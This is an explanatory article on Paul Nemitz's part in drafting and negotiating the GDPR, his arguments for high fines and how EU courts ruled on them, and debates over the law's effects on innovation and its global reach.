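# Paul Nemitz, the GDPR and its use as a model for AI law

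## What is the GDPR, and what part did Paul Nemitz play in making it?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union law that governs how companies, public bodies and other organisations may collect, store and use information about people. The EU adopted it in April 2016 to replace a 1995 directive, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Paul Nemitz, a German lawyer, headed the European Commission directorate responsible for data protection while the Commission prepared the law and the EU institutions negotiated it. He has since become one of its most active defenders, and he argues that laws on artificial intelligence should copy its design. The evidence supports a narrower role for him than conference organisers and journalists often suggest when they present the GDPR as his work.

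### What the law requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information about a living person who is or could be identified. This includes names, customer numbers and records of a phone's movements. The main duties fall on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to use the data. A processor, such as a cloud provider, handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. The law applies to controllers established in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It does not cover private household activity, or the work of police and prosecutors on crime, for which the EU passed a separate directive.

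A controller needs a legal ground for everything it does with personal data. Consent is the best known of the six grounds. Others include a contract with the person, a legal obligation, and the controller's "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests outweigh them. The controller must also tell people what it is doing with their data, collect only what it needs for stated purposes, keep the data accurate and secure, and delete it when it is no longer needed. It must be able to prove that it does all this, a duty known as accountability.

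People can demand a copy of their data, have errors corrected, object to some uses, have the data erased in certain circumstances, and move it to another service. With some exceptions, they also have a right not to face decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Each member state has an independent data protection authority, which investigates complaints, can order a controller to stop processing data, and can impose fines tied to worldwide turnover.

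Much of this was already in the 1995 directive, which contained the main principles, the rights of access and correction, and an earlier version of the rule on automated decisions. But a directive obliges each member state to reach a result and leaves it to write its own statute, so companies working across Europe faced a different law in every country. The GDPR is a regulation, so it applies directly, as a single text. It also added the right to move data between services, a duty to report most data breaches to the authority within 72 hours, direct duties for processors, and far heavier penalties. In exchange, it dropped the general requirement to notify the authorities of data processing in advance.

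### From consultation to proposal, 2009 to 2012

Three institutions make an EU law of this kind. The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each amend it, and it becomes law only when both accept the same text. Inside the Commission, a unit of specialists usually drafts the proposal under a director, who supervises several units and answers to the head of the department. A commissioner, supported by a private office of political advisers, then takes the draft to the full college of commissioners, which adopts it collectively.

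In 2009 the Commission opened a public consultation on the 1995 directive. In late 2010 it issued a Communication, a policy paper without legal force, on a "comprehensive approach" to data protection, and consulted the public again. The legal scholar Gerrit Hornung, writing soon after the draft regulation appeared, noted that the Commission had first proposed the existing directive in September 1990, before the World Wide Web existed.

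Nemitz became director for fundamental rights and Union citizenship in 2011, after the Commission had committed to reform. He had studied law in Hamburg and Washington, represented the Commission in cases before the EU courts, and worked in its departments for trade, transport and maritime affairs. *Paul Nemitz*, a biography from the College of Europe, the postgraduate institute in Bruges where he teaches, lists selected publications. Those from before 2011 include many on state aid, fisheries and the workings of the Commission, but none on data protection. He seems to have come to the subject as an experienced EU litigator rather than a specialist.

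The most detailed contemporary account of Nemitz's work on the reform dates from 17 November 2011. At a conference in Cologne, he announced that the Commission would propose a regulation instead of a directive. He argued that a single text would make the law less complex, and that businesses, especially smaller ones, had asked for clear and uniform rules. The organiser, a German data protection association, published a report of the plan, which the law firm Hunton summarised in *German Data Protection Association Issues Report on Uniform Data Protection Law*. Much of the design of the 2016 law was already in that plan, before Parliament or the Council had worked on it.

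| Plan reported in November 2011 | Law adopted in 2016 |
|---|---|
| One directly applicable regulation for all member states | Kept, with room for national rules on some matters, such as employment |
| A company working in several countries answers only to the authority where it has its headquarters | That authority leads, but others concerned can object, and a European board settles disputes |
| People can still turn to the authority in their home country | Kept |
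| Large companies must appoint a data protection officer | The duty depends on what an organisation does with data, whatever its size |
| The same companies must assess the effect of their IT on privacy | Any controller must do so where the risk to people is likely to be high |
| Privacy-friendly default settings "in certain cases" | A general duty for controllers |

Nemitz's superiors could still change the draft. When Viviane Reding, the commissioner for justice, sent it to her fellow commissioners late in 2011, it contained an Article 42 that would have restricted handing Europeans' data to foreign authorities. *EU-USA data surveillance*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, cites a *Financial Times* report that the commissioners deleted the article after high-level American lobbying. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch Liberal member of the European Parliament, told EUobserver that it was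 deleted because the US mission had been involved in the drafting. Parliament later restored a version of the clause, which survives as Article 48.

The European Commission adopted the proposal on 25 January 2012, and Reding presented it to the press. In Agence Europe's *Making EU the reference on data protection* (2012), she justifies the reform by saying, "There was no internet in 1995". Nemitz helped to explain the proposed reform in a long interview with the reporter Seamus Kearney, which Euronews released unedited as *Bonus ITV*.

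### Four years of negotiation

In Parliament, the proposal went to the civil liberties committee, which appointed Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, as rapporteur, the member who steers a proposal through Parliament. Some political groups objected to giving such a large proposal to a small party and forced a vote on his appointment. Moulonguet (2016), in *What drives the European Parliament?*, counted 3,998 requested amendments in all. Most came from the civil liberties committee. Agence Europe's *Vote postponed after 3133 personal data amendments introduced* (2013) put the committee's total at 3,133, although the committee's chair cited 2,783 on the same day.

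Hildén (2019), in a doctoral dissertation on how the GDPR came about, noted its reputation as one of the most lobbied laws in the EU's history. Both companies and the US government lobbied on it. In a letter of December 2012, Reding rebuked the US ambassador to the EU, William Kennard, for claiming that the law would require explicit consent in every case. Campaigners obtained the letter through freedom-of-information requests, and Access Now's *FOIA documents reveal intensity of US lobbying against the DPR* quotes it. Departments normally draft such letters, so Nemitz's staff may well have written this one, but Reding signed it.

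Albrecht's committee backed the report by 51 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, and the full Parliament backed it on 12 March 2014 by 621 to 10, with 22 abstentions. Parliament's text protected individuals more strongly than the Commission's and provided for higher fines. The participants Moulonguet interviewed widely agreed that Albrecht and the committee were the main reason for these differences. One parliamentary assistant thought a business-minded committee would have left hardly any protection in the text. Moulonguet also reads the size of the majority as a sign of Albrecht's influence. This is weaker evidence, because Edward Snowden's disclosures about American mass surveillance began in June 2013, after the amendments were tabled but before the votes.

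The Council moved more slowly. Its working party of national officials went through the draft chapter by chapter. According to a note by the Council of the European Union (2013), the presidency rewrote the first four chapters, with lighter duties for low-risk uses of data and more flexibility for public bodies. Ministers agreed their position on 15 June 2015. Nine days later the three institutions opened a trilogue, the closed talks in which they settle a common text. The negotiators worked from the Commission's proposal, Parliament's resolution and the Council's position, according to *Europe's big opportunity* (2015), an opinion by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). They reached a deal on 15 December 2015. The Council adopted the text on 8 April 2016, Parliament approved it on 14 April, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 27 April.

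There is little public record of what Nemitz did during these years. His own list of interventions includes a broadcast debate in New York in March 2015 on whether the United States should adopt a "right to be forgotten" online, which is close to the GDPR's right to erasure. The official record of the negotiation, EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2012/0011/COD*, lists eleven dates between December 2012 and June 2015 on which the Council or its preparatory bodies discussed the proposal, but it does not name the officials who spoke for the Commission.

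### How much of the GDPR is his?

Nemitz's biographies repeatedly call him the "lead director" for the reform. The official record supports this in a modest sense. It lists his department, the Directorate-General for Justice, as the leading service, and data protection belonged to his directorate. The European Commission's *Paul F. Nemitz* (2013), a curriculum vitae from his time as director, lists data protection as one of several responsibilities, alongside free movement of people, the fight against hate speech and racism, and the rights of the child. The words "lead Director" appear in a later version, the European Commission's *Paul F. Nemitz*, which dates from after he moved to another post in 2017. Other organisations repeat the phrase almost word for word, probably from the same text, so the repetition adds little evidence.

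Stronger claims about Nemitz's role have weaker support. SecurityWeek's *The Starter Pistol Has Been Fired for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Europe*, an article about his 2018 paper on AI and democracy, credits him with turning the principles of data privacy into the legal text that became the GDPR, but cites no source. Those principles had been in a legal text since 1995. Hunton's *LIBE Committee Debates Proposed EU General Data Protection Regulation* reports that Albrecht told the committee in March 2013 that nobody disputed them and that the new law was meant to harmonise how countries applied them. A director also wouldn't normally write such a text alone. The department had a specialist data protection unit, and Human Rights Estonia's *Thomas Zerdick* describes one of its policy officers, a former data protection attorney.

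LSTS's *Paul Nemitz*, from a research centre in Brussels, says that Nemitz "led negotiations" on the GDPR. That is misleading if it suggests that he made the deal. Parliament and the Council had to agree with each other, and the Commission's role was to defend its proposal and help them compromise. FutureLaw's *Paul Nemitz*, a speaker's page for a 2026 conference, goes furthest by giving him the promotional title "Godfather of the GDPR".

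Reding has the clearest claim to political authorship. As the responsible commissioner, she took the proposal through the college and defended it against Washington. The role of her chief of staff, Martin Selmayr, is less clear. He worked between Nemitz's department and the commissioner and had every opportunity to alter the draft, but neither he nor Nemitz appears in the official procedure file. Selmayr co-edited a German commentary on the GDPR, for which Nemitz wrote the part on remedies, liability and penalties. None of the biographies or procedural records identifies an article of the law that Nemitz drafted or a dispute that he settled.

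Nemitz's strongest claim to credit for the GDPR is that he held the same post from before the proposal until after adoption. Reding left the Commission in 2014, and Věra Jourová was the responsible commissioner when the law passed. His directorate's job was to keep the Commission's position coherent through that change and thousands of amendments. It is reasonable to call him the senior official who managed the GDPR for the Commission, but not its author, because many other people contributed to it.

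### Later posts

As director, Nemitz also led negotiations on the EU-US Privacy Shield, a 2016 arrangement that let companies send personal data from the EU to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice annulled it in July 2020 because American surveillance law did not give Europeans adequate protection or an effective remedy.

Nemitz became principal adviser to the head of the justice department in April 2017 and retired in 2025. He remains a visiting professor at the College of Europe, where he teaches a seminar on AI law and data protection law.

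He is also a member of the General Assembly of noyb, a Vienna group that brings complaints and lawsuits under the GDPR. Its chairman is Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer whose case brought down the Privacy Shield. The assembly meets once every two years and appoints the Executive Board. Tech Policy Press' *Paul Nemitz*, a contributor's biography, includes noyb among the bodies of which he is "Member of the Board or Trustee", but noyb's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists him in the assembly and not among the board's three members. He already belonged to the assembly in December 2024, according to noyb's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), while he still worked for the Commission. Albrecht is also a member.

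## How does Nemitz think the GDPR should be enforced, and has it been?

Nemitz believes that companies obey the GDPR when breaking it costs more than complying, and that this depends mainly on public authorities willing to impose high fines. Nemitz (2018) made this argument in *Fines under the GDPR* in October 2018, five months after the law began to apply, and urged data protection authorities to use their new powers as competition authorities use theirs. The EU's Court of Justice has since accepted parts of his legal reading and rejected others. Data protection fines in Europe are now far higher than any before 2018, but Nemitz still considers the chance of detection too low.

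### The case for high fines

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two maximum fines. For breaches of more technical duties, such as securing data or reporting a leak, the maximum is 10 million euros or, for an undertaking, 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It doubles to 20 million euros or 4% for breaches of the basic principles or of people's rights, and for disobeying an authority's order. Every fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The authority must weigh eleven factors, including how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional or negligent, and what the company gained from it.

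These sums were new to data protection. The largest earlier fine that Nemitz found from a European data protection authority was 5.88 million euros, in Italy. France's authority fined Google 150,000 euros in 2014, the most it could impose. The fine was 0.0003% of Google's turnover, and Reding called it "pocket money", according to *EU General Data Protection Regulation Sanctions in Theory and in Practice* (Voss and Bouthinon-Dumas, 2021).

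Nemitz wanted data protection authorities to learn from competition law when setting fines, rather than start from their old practice. Under competition law, the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover, and it fined Google 2.42 billion euros in 2017. He argued that companies break both kinds of law for similar reasons, since compliance costs money and a breach can be profitable. GDPR fines cannot match the largest competition fines because their ceiling is lower, but he thought they should move closer.

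The turnover cap comes from competition law, as does the concept of an undertaking. An undertaking is a whole economic unit, often a parent company with its subsidiaries, whatever its legal structure. Without this concept, a large group could keep its maximum fine small by placing its data processing in a small subsidiary.

Nemitz also proposed borrowing leniency from cartel cases, where the first company to confess can escape some or all of its fine if it supplies evidence against the others. He thought this could work where several companies handle the same data, such as a cloud provider and its customers. He also thought a company that lied to the authority should pay a higher fine. His example was the Commission's 110 million euro fine on Facebook in 2017 for giving misleading information, while it was buying WhatsApp, about whether it could match users' accounts on the two services.

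Nemitz expected private lawsuits to matter much less than public enforcement. People can claim compensation under the GDPR, but they rarely know what a company does with their data, and the company has far more money and information. In competition law, damages claims often succeed only after an authority has established the breach. He concluded that giving people ever more rights would do little for compliance without strong public enforcement.

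Two of his other positions are more contentious. He argued that authorities should not let companies calculate fines in advance, because companies could then treat them as a business expense and raise prices to cover them. He also argued that an authority that finds a breach must normally impose a fine. Under Recital 148, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a reprimand may replace a fine if the infringement is minor or if the fine would be a disproportionate burden on an individual rather than a company. Nemitz read these as the only exceptions, so he thought the authority must impose a fine in every other case, though it keeps some choice about the amount.

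### Chance of detection times size of fine

Nemitz measures deterrence as the likelihood that an authority detects a breach multiplied by the likely size of the fine. A company that thinks only about money will break the law if the result is smaller than its gain from the breach.

A hypothetical company with a worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 800 million euros under the GDPR's 4% ceiling. If it stood to gain 100 million euros from a breach and had a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most 80 million euros, so the breach would be profitable. If the authority always imposed the maximum fine, the company would break even at a 12.5% chance of being caught and lose money above that.

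| Chance of detection | Expected cost of an 800 million euro fine | Fine needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 million | 2 billion, above the legal maximum |
| 10% | 80 million | 1 billion, above the legal maximum |
| 12.5% | 100 million | 800 million |
| 25% | 200 million | 400 million |
| 50% | 400 million | 200 million |

Nemitz concluded that governments that dislike high fines can have lower ones if they give their data protection authorities enough staff and equipment to catch more offenders. Until they do, in his view, the few companies caught must pay substantially more.

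The example also implies, though he did not discuss it, that no lawful fine is large enough to deter this company if the chance of detection is below 12.5%, so higher fines can only partly make up for weak detection. The model leaves out the chance that a court reduces the fine, as well as other consequences of being caught that would make the breach less attractive, such as bad publicity or an order to delete the data.

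There is also a legal difficulty, because Article 83 does not list the chance of detection as a factor in setting fines. An authority that raised a fine because other offenders go undetected would have to justify the increase as necessary for deterrence and still proportionate to the case.

### Three rulings on his reading of the law

In October 2019 Berlin's data protection authority imposed a fine of 14.4 million euros, and 15 much smaller ones, on Deutsche Wohnen, a property group with about 163,000 homes. The group had kept tenants' identity documents, tax records and health insurance data in an electronic archive without ensuring that it deleted what it no longer needed. The authority had raised the problem in 2017, before the GDPR applied. A Berlin court overturned the fine in 2021, ruling that German law allowed fines on companies only if someone in management had committed the offence.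 A higher court then referred the case to the European Court of Justice.

Nemitz wrote that a fine did not require fault by the board or the chief executive. The Court of Justice of the European Union later supported this view in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). It held that a company is liable for breaches by anyone acting on its behalf in the course of its business. The authority need not identify the person responsible, and management need not have taken part in the breach or known of it.

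But he had also written that a fine under Article 83 did not require intent or negligence, which affected only the amount. The Court rejected this. It pointed out that Article 83 lists the "intentional or negligent character" of a breach among the factors to weigh, and that none of them suggests a blameless company could be liable. It added that the EU legislature had not found fines without fault necessary for a high level of protection.

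Requiring fault weakens Nemitz's position only slightly in practice. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct infringed the GDPR, whether or not it actually knew. Few large companies with legal departments could avoid a finding of fault under that test. Nemitz himself found it hard to imagine a company repeatedly breaking the law without being at least negligent.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also limited what authorities can borrow from competition law. The concept of an undertaking affects the size of a fine, but not whether an authority may impose one. In competition law, as Nemitz noted, a parent company can be liable for a subsidiary that essentially follows its instructions. Under the GDPR, however, the authority must first show that the company it wants to fine is a controller or processor responsible for the breach.

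The case then returned to Berlin, where the regional court gave judgment in June 2026. It found an intentional breach but set the main fine at 900,000 euros, about 6% of the original. According to Die Zeit's *Deutsche Wohnen* (2026), the presiding judge said the company had cooperated and worked on a lawful system but could have moved faster. Reuter's *Deutsche Wohnen kommt mit blauem Auge davon* (2026) adds that the judges considered that the breaches dated from the GDPR's introductory phase, and that the authority itself had struggled to adapt to the new law and to document the facts well enough for court.

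Nemitz warned in 2018 that companies would fight fines all the way to the final court of appeal, and that authorities needed staff who could withstand this. Deutsche Wohnen's fine took more than six and a half years to reach this result. A long delay and a possible 94% reduction both make a fine less of a deterrent to a company considering a breach.

A 2024 ruling went against his claim that authorities must impose fines. An employee of a savings bank in the German state of Hesse had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined the employee, who confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed them on. It reported the breach to the state's data protection commissioner but did not tell the customer, who found out by chance and complained. When the commissioner took no action against the bank, the customer asked a court to order a fine. The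 Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that an authority does not have to use its corrective powers, including fines, in every case of breach (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-768/21*, 2024).

The judges could have treated this as a minor infringement and left Nemitz's two exceptions intact. Instead, they ruled more broadly that an authority may also refrain from action where the controller had suitable safeguards in place and, once aware of the breach, promptly ended it and prevented a repeat. Nemitz took the two exceptions in recital 148 as a complete list, but the full text in the Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024) shows that the judges cited them in support of the authorities' discretion.

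Under the ruling, authorities must still act where a measure is appropriate, necessary and proportionate, and may decline to act only "exceptionally". But they can choose a reprimand or an order instead of a fine, and the victim has no right to demand a fine.

Nemitz's view on the size of corporate groups has fared better in court. ILVA, a Danish furniture chain, had kept former customers' data for too long. In Denmark the criminal courts impose GDPR fines, and the prosecutor asked for 1.5 million kroner, about 200,000 euros, based partly on the turnover of the group that owns the chain. The first court looked only at ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner (Slaughter and May, *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*). In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the whole group's turnover sets the maximum fine (Pingen 2025, *ECJ*). The fine must still be proportionate to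 the breach, but the group's size matters here too, because the court has to consider the payer's real economic capacity (McCann FitzGerald, *Quite the "undertaking"*).

Nemitz had argued this in 2018, and it protects the part of his design that matters most for large technology companies. It doesn't mean that a small breach by a subsidiary should cost 4% of the group's turnover.

### How predictable should a fine be?

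When Nemitz wrote his paper, the only common guidance on fines was a 2017 document from the Article 29 Working Party, the pre-GDPR forum of national authorities. He praised it for staying vague about amounts and hoped that later guidance would not let companies work out their fines in advance.

Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, has since published a five-step method in *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023). A data protection authority first identifies the conduct it can punish, then sets a starting amount based on the type of breach, its seriousness and the undertaking's turnover. It adjusts this amount for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, checks the result against the legal maximum, and finally assesses whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

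The Board partly shares Nemitz's concern. It wants authorities to use the same starting point but does not ask them to reach the same result, and it notes that guidance need not allow a company to calculate its fine precisely. Still, a company can now make a rough estimate. The starting amount is up to 10% of the legal maximum for a breach of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium and 20% to 100% for high. For the invented company above, these ranges are up to 80 million euros, 80 to 160 million, and 160 to 800 million.

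The European Data Protection Board departs further from Nemitz's view on routine breaches. It says authorities may set fixed fines for certain types of infringement and recommends that they announce the amounts beforehand, which is the kind of price list he wanted to avoid. The danger seems modest for routine breaches as long as the fine exceeds what the company saves by breaking the rule, and a known penalty may save investigators' time for larger cases.

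Nemitz also wanted authorities to treat similar cases alike, give reasons for their fines and publish all of them in a common database. Each of these would help a company's lawyers predict the next fine, which is in tension with his aim of keeping fines unpredictable. He could reasonably reply that a rough forecast is harmless if the expected fine is well above the profit, but in that case the fine deters because of its size, and secrecy adds little.

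### Fines since 2018

According to the Commission's second report on the GDPR, published in July 2024, data protection authorities had imposed more than 6,680 fines since 2018, worth about 4.2 billion euros. They were receiving over 100,000 complaints a year and had opened more than 20,000 investigations on their own initiative. Ueberschlag (2025) gives these figures in *Data protection in the EU and Switzerland*, a publication of the Center for Digital Trust in Lausanne.

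That is roughly one fine for every 90 complaints, but this ratio is a poor measure of how often authorities detect breaches. Many complaints are unfounded or end in a settlement, several can concern the same company, and unnoticed breaches produce no complaints. No reliable figure exists for the share of breaches that authorities discover, so nobody can use Nemitz's formula to calculate how much the GDPR deters breaches.

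A few decisions also account for much of the total. Ireland had imposed about 2.8 billion euros in fines and Luxembourg 746 million, with almost all of Luxembourg's share coming from a 2021 fine that Amazon challenged in court. All the other authorities together had imposed roughly 650 million euros in six years. By January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper, which includes the United Kingdom in its count, put the total at about 7.1 billion euros, of which about 1.2 billion came from 2025. The Irish authority imposed the largest fine of that year, 530 million euros on TikTok for sending Europeans' data to China.

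Ireland imposed the largest fine in these totals, 1.2 billion euros, on Facebook's parent company, Meta, in May 2023 for sending users' data to the United States. The fine was about 1% of Meta's turnover in the previous year, a quarter of the legal maximum.

### Ireland and the lead-authority system

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish data protection authority leads cross-border investigations of them. This system, known as the one-stop shop, spares companies from dealing with 27 authorities, but it makes enforcement across the EU depend on the energy and resources of one of them.

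In 2021, Voss and Bouthinon-Dumas complained that Ireland had failed to act against the technology giants, which weakened the deterrent effect of the whole law. Ireland has since imposed fines, but these do not fully remove the suspicion that it is too lenient. In the Meta case, the Irish authority had proposed to stop the data transfers without imposing a fine. Other authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board ordered Ireland to impose one, which is the largest in the GDPR's history.

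Ireland also went to court to challenge the Board's instructions to widen its investigations into Meta's services. Those investigations had begun with complaints from noyb, the group whose assembly Nemitz belongs to. The EU's General Court dismissed the challenge in January 2025 and confirmed that the Board can require a lead authority to broaden an investigation, as Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* reports. This gives the other authorities a remedy when a lead authority investigates too narrowly, but it does not make the first investigation any faster.

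In an interview with Ueberschlag the same month, Nemitz said authorities were imposing higher fines, which he welcomed, but were still unlikely to detect a given breach because organisations use personal data everywhere. He cited unnamed studies that found up to 80% of websites in some member states failed even basic requirements, such as having an accessible privacy policy. He wanted authorities to keep raising fines and to investigate large companies on their own initiative. He said they should systematically use their full powers against these companies, including fines of up to 4% of turnover and orders to stop processing or delete data.

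He also compared Europe unfavourably with the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposed a 5 billion dollar penalty on Facebook in 2019. That penalty was larger than Europe's, but Facebook agreed to it in a settlement over its violation of an earlier order. The FTC generally cannot impose such sums for a first privacy offence, though a European authority can.

In the interview, Nemitz expected the EU to adopt rules soon that would help authorities work together across borders. It adopted them in November 2025, and they apply from April 2027. Under the regulation, cross-border investigations should take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Authorities must follow common rules on which complaints they accept and when the parties can comment. The lead authority must share its view of the main issues with the others early on, so that they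 can object before it has spent years on a case. During the negotiations, noyb argued that the added procedural steps could make cases slower and more complicated.

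## How does Nemitz defend the GDPR, and does he think the world follows it?

Nemitz himself complains that the GDPR is weakly enforced, but other critics object to the law itself. They say that law moves too slowly for technology, and that the GDPR is too vague and stifles innovation. In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, Nemitz (2018) replied that opponents had raised the same arguments before the 1995 directive and again during the GDPR negotiations, and that legislators had rightly rejected them. He makes a good case for general rules over detailed ones, but later research undermines his confidence that such rules help innovation. He also makes more modest claims about the GDPR's influence abroad than some of his admirers do.

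### Is law too slow for technology?

Nemitz answers that a technology-neutral law does not need to keep up with new inventions, because its general terms cover them as they appear. His example is the definition of personal data. In 2018 researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory in Paris published a tool that maps 5,000 points on a moving human body. Nemitz expected the fashion industry to use it to match clothes to bodies. He also thought it would probably make anyone identifiable from behind, since each person's shape and movements are unique. Video that shows no faces would then become personal data without any change to the law's wording, and whoever holds it would need a legal ground for using it.

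A court case he discusses elsewhere in the paper is stronger evidence, because it actually happened. In 2014 the Court of Justice applied the 1995 directive to Google's search engine, which did not exist when the EU adopted the directive. Google had argued that European law did not apply to its searches and that a search engine did not process personal data. The Court rejected both arguments.

However, a law can cover a new technology without regulating it well. G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, argues that the GDPR's rules on lawful processing, accuracy and erasure are difficult, perhaps impossible, to apply to generative AI. A shop can delete a customer's row from its database, but a language model has no such row because training spreads information about a person across billions of numbers that also encode everything else the model has learned. Nemitz's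 body-shape example tests only the easier question of whether the GDPR applies to a new technology.

### Is the text too vague?

Nemitz rejects the comparison some engineers make when they complain that the GDPR lacks the precision of good computer code. He argues that democratic laws come out of compromise, and the GDPR's negotiators faced nearly 4,000 amendments. People who can reason apply the law, and judges settle disputes about it, so its meaning can develop without constant rewriting. He calls it "simply anti-democratic" to demand that law be as precise as code or change as quickly, because deliberation and fair procedure take time.

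He adds that lobbyists attacked the same drafts for giving too little legal certainty and for being too rigid for the future, and concludes that they only wanted to discredit the law. But a text can be vague in one place and rigid in another. The "legitimate interests" ground leaves a company to weigh its own needs against other people's, while the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach leaves it little choice. Companies also want different things from a law. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, expect some AI companies to find new rules too prescriptive and others to find them too vague, which sounds more like ordinary disagreement than bad faith.

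Interpretation by judges works, but it is slow. The Court of Justice settled only in 2023 whether a GDPR fine requires fault. Even Nemitz had misread that point, and a small company could hardly have done better. His argument justifies general wording, but the uncertainty disproportionately burdens businesses without legal departments.

### Does regulation kill innovation?

Nemitz told the Spanish newspaper El País that the claim that law kills innovation is the simplest and most mistaken myth in any debate about regulation (Paniagua, 2021, *El mantra de que la ley mata la innovación es falso*). He said safety rules make technology acceptable to society and reward companies that find better and cheaper ways to make it safe. He also argued that law, unlike markets, can direct innovation towards the public interest. In 2018 he compared the GDPR with environmental law, which he credits with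 pushing General Electric and other manufacturers towards cleaner products. He expected the GDPR to similarly push companies towards products that better protect privacy.

In their 2025 article, Nemitz and Oueslati describe a corporate habit of "complain, then comply". They write that Google first claimed it could not handle requests under the right to erasure, but now smoothly removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. They say car makers likewise protest against each new emissions target and meet it soon afterwards. The car example is awkward because some companies cheat instead of complying, as Volkswagen did in the emissions fraud that Nemitz's own 2018 paper mentions.

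The Google example also leaves out the concerns of critics of the right to erasure. In the 2015 Intelligence Squared debate in New York, Nemitz and the law professor Eric Posner argued for an American "right to be forgotten". Nemitz disliked the phrase and preferred "deletion right", according to SC Magazine. He defended the right by saying that it removes links from search results, not the original pages, and that links about public figures usually stay (Roberts, 2015, *The right to be forgotten from Google?*). Nemitz also warned that dictatorships depend on constant surveillance. Posner summarised this argument in *Debate about the right to be forgotten*, writing that information available to everyone is also available to a government that wants to control people.

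Their opponents were Andrew McLaughlin, a former Google policy director, and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School. They objected that Google would find it easier to grant a request than to risk an expensive legal dispute. Zittrain likened removing links to leaving a book in the library and burning the catalogue. Support for the motion fell from 36% before the debate to 35% after it, while opposition rose from 26% to 56%, according to Stanford CIS, though an audience vote doesn't show who was right. McLaughlin and Zittrain feared that Google would comply too readily, not that it would be unable to comply, and hundreds of thousands of removals a year are consistent with that fear.

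### What economists have measured

Google can also afford to comply, so its example is weak evidence about smaller companies. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied a market full of smaller companies. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, which includes the GDPR's first year and a half. They concluded that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

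Many of the lost apps may have been abandoned or hardly used, in which case users lost little. But NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell, by more than 40%. In the economists' model of how developers decide to enter the market and how users choose apps, the GDPR lowers long-run consumer surplus, the benefit users get beyond what an app costs them, by about a third.

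These large estimates deserve some caution. A study that follows one app store over time cannot easily separate the effects of the GDPR from those of other changes in 2018. The estimated loss also depends on the model's assumptions, and the economists do not weigh it against the value of better privacy. The surviving apps did become less intrusive, as Nemitz would have predicted.

Other research points to smaller losses. Berggren (2025) reviewed the literature for Sweden's National Board of Trade in *The GDPR and International Trade*. One study he cites found that profit margins at data-intensive European firms grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at American ones in the law's first year. Another found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%, with a heavier burden on small firms. Venture investment in technology firms also fell when the GDPR came in, and European companies stored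 and processed less data.

Berggren's review also cites evidence that supports Nemitz. The OECD and the World Trade Organization estimate that if every country abolished its rules on data flows, trade would become cheaper but people would trust it less, and world output would fall by nearly 1%. Countries with comprehensive domestic data protection laws also tend to trade more in digital services, although the GDPR's restrictions on sending data abroad are associated with less of this trade. This suggests that the domestic protection Nemitz values most may do less economic damage than the transfer rules.

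The studies contradict the claim that the GDPR has killed innovation, but they also contradict Nemitz's view that the objection is a myth. They suggest that the GDPR discouraged a substantial number of products, especially from small developers. Nemitz has a point that law can change the kind of product companies develop, but that is a separate question from how many products they give up.

### The Brussels effect, and what Nemitz claims

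Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, uses the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set rules for the rest of the world. A company that wants access to the EU's 450 million consumers has to follow EU rules there, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to run separate systems. Bradford calls this the de facto effect. The de jure effect occurs when legislators elsewhere pass similar laws.

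Nemitz does not use the phrase in his 2018 paper, the El País interview or the article with Oueslati. FutureLaw says in a promotional speaker biography that his work on the GDPR and the Privacy Shield set "the global standard for data privacy". When Paniagua remarked that even China was starting to regulate its technology companies, Nemitz replied that the companies had become powerful enough to threaten any state's ability to govern. He did not credit Europe's example. He wanted cooperation with the United States, and had helped to write a transatlantic manifesto listing 17 areas for joint action, from competition and tax to data governance.

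His boldest claim about European influence concerns AI rather than the GDPR. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, but Nemitz and Oueslati argue that it will create a "global standard of care". Under American law, a company that fails to take reasonable care is liable for the harm this causes. If an AI system did damage that the code's measures would have prevented, the victim could cite the code as proof of what a careful company would have done. Nemitz and Oueslati predict that American judges will eventually impose punitive damages on companies that ignore the code.

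This would be a third way for European rules to spread, through foreign courts. A weak version of this is plausible, because American courts consider published safety standards when deciding what counts as reasonable care. But a voluntary foreign code would not bind them, and punitive damages usually require something worse than carelessness. Nemitz and Oueslati do not cite a case in which an American court has used a European code this way.

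### How far has the GDPR spread?

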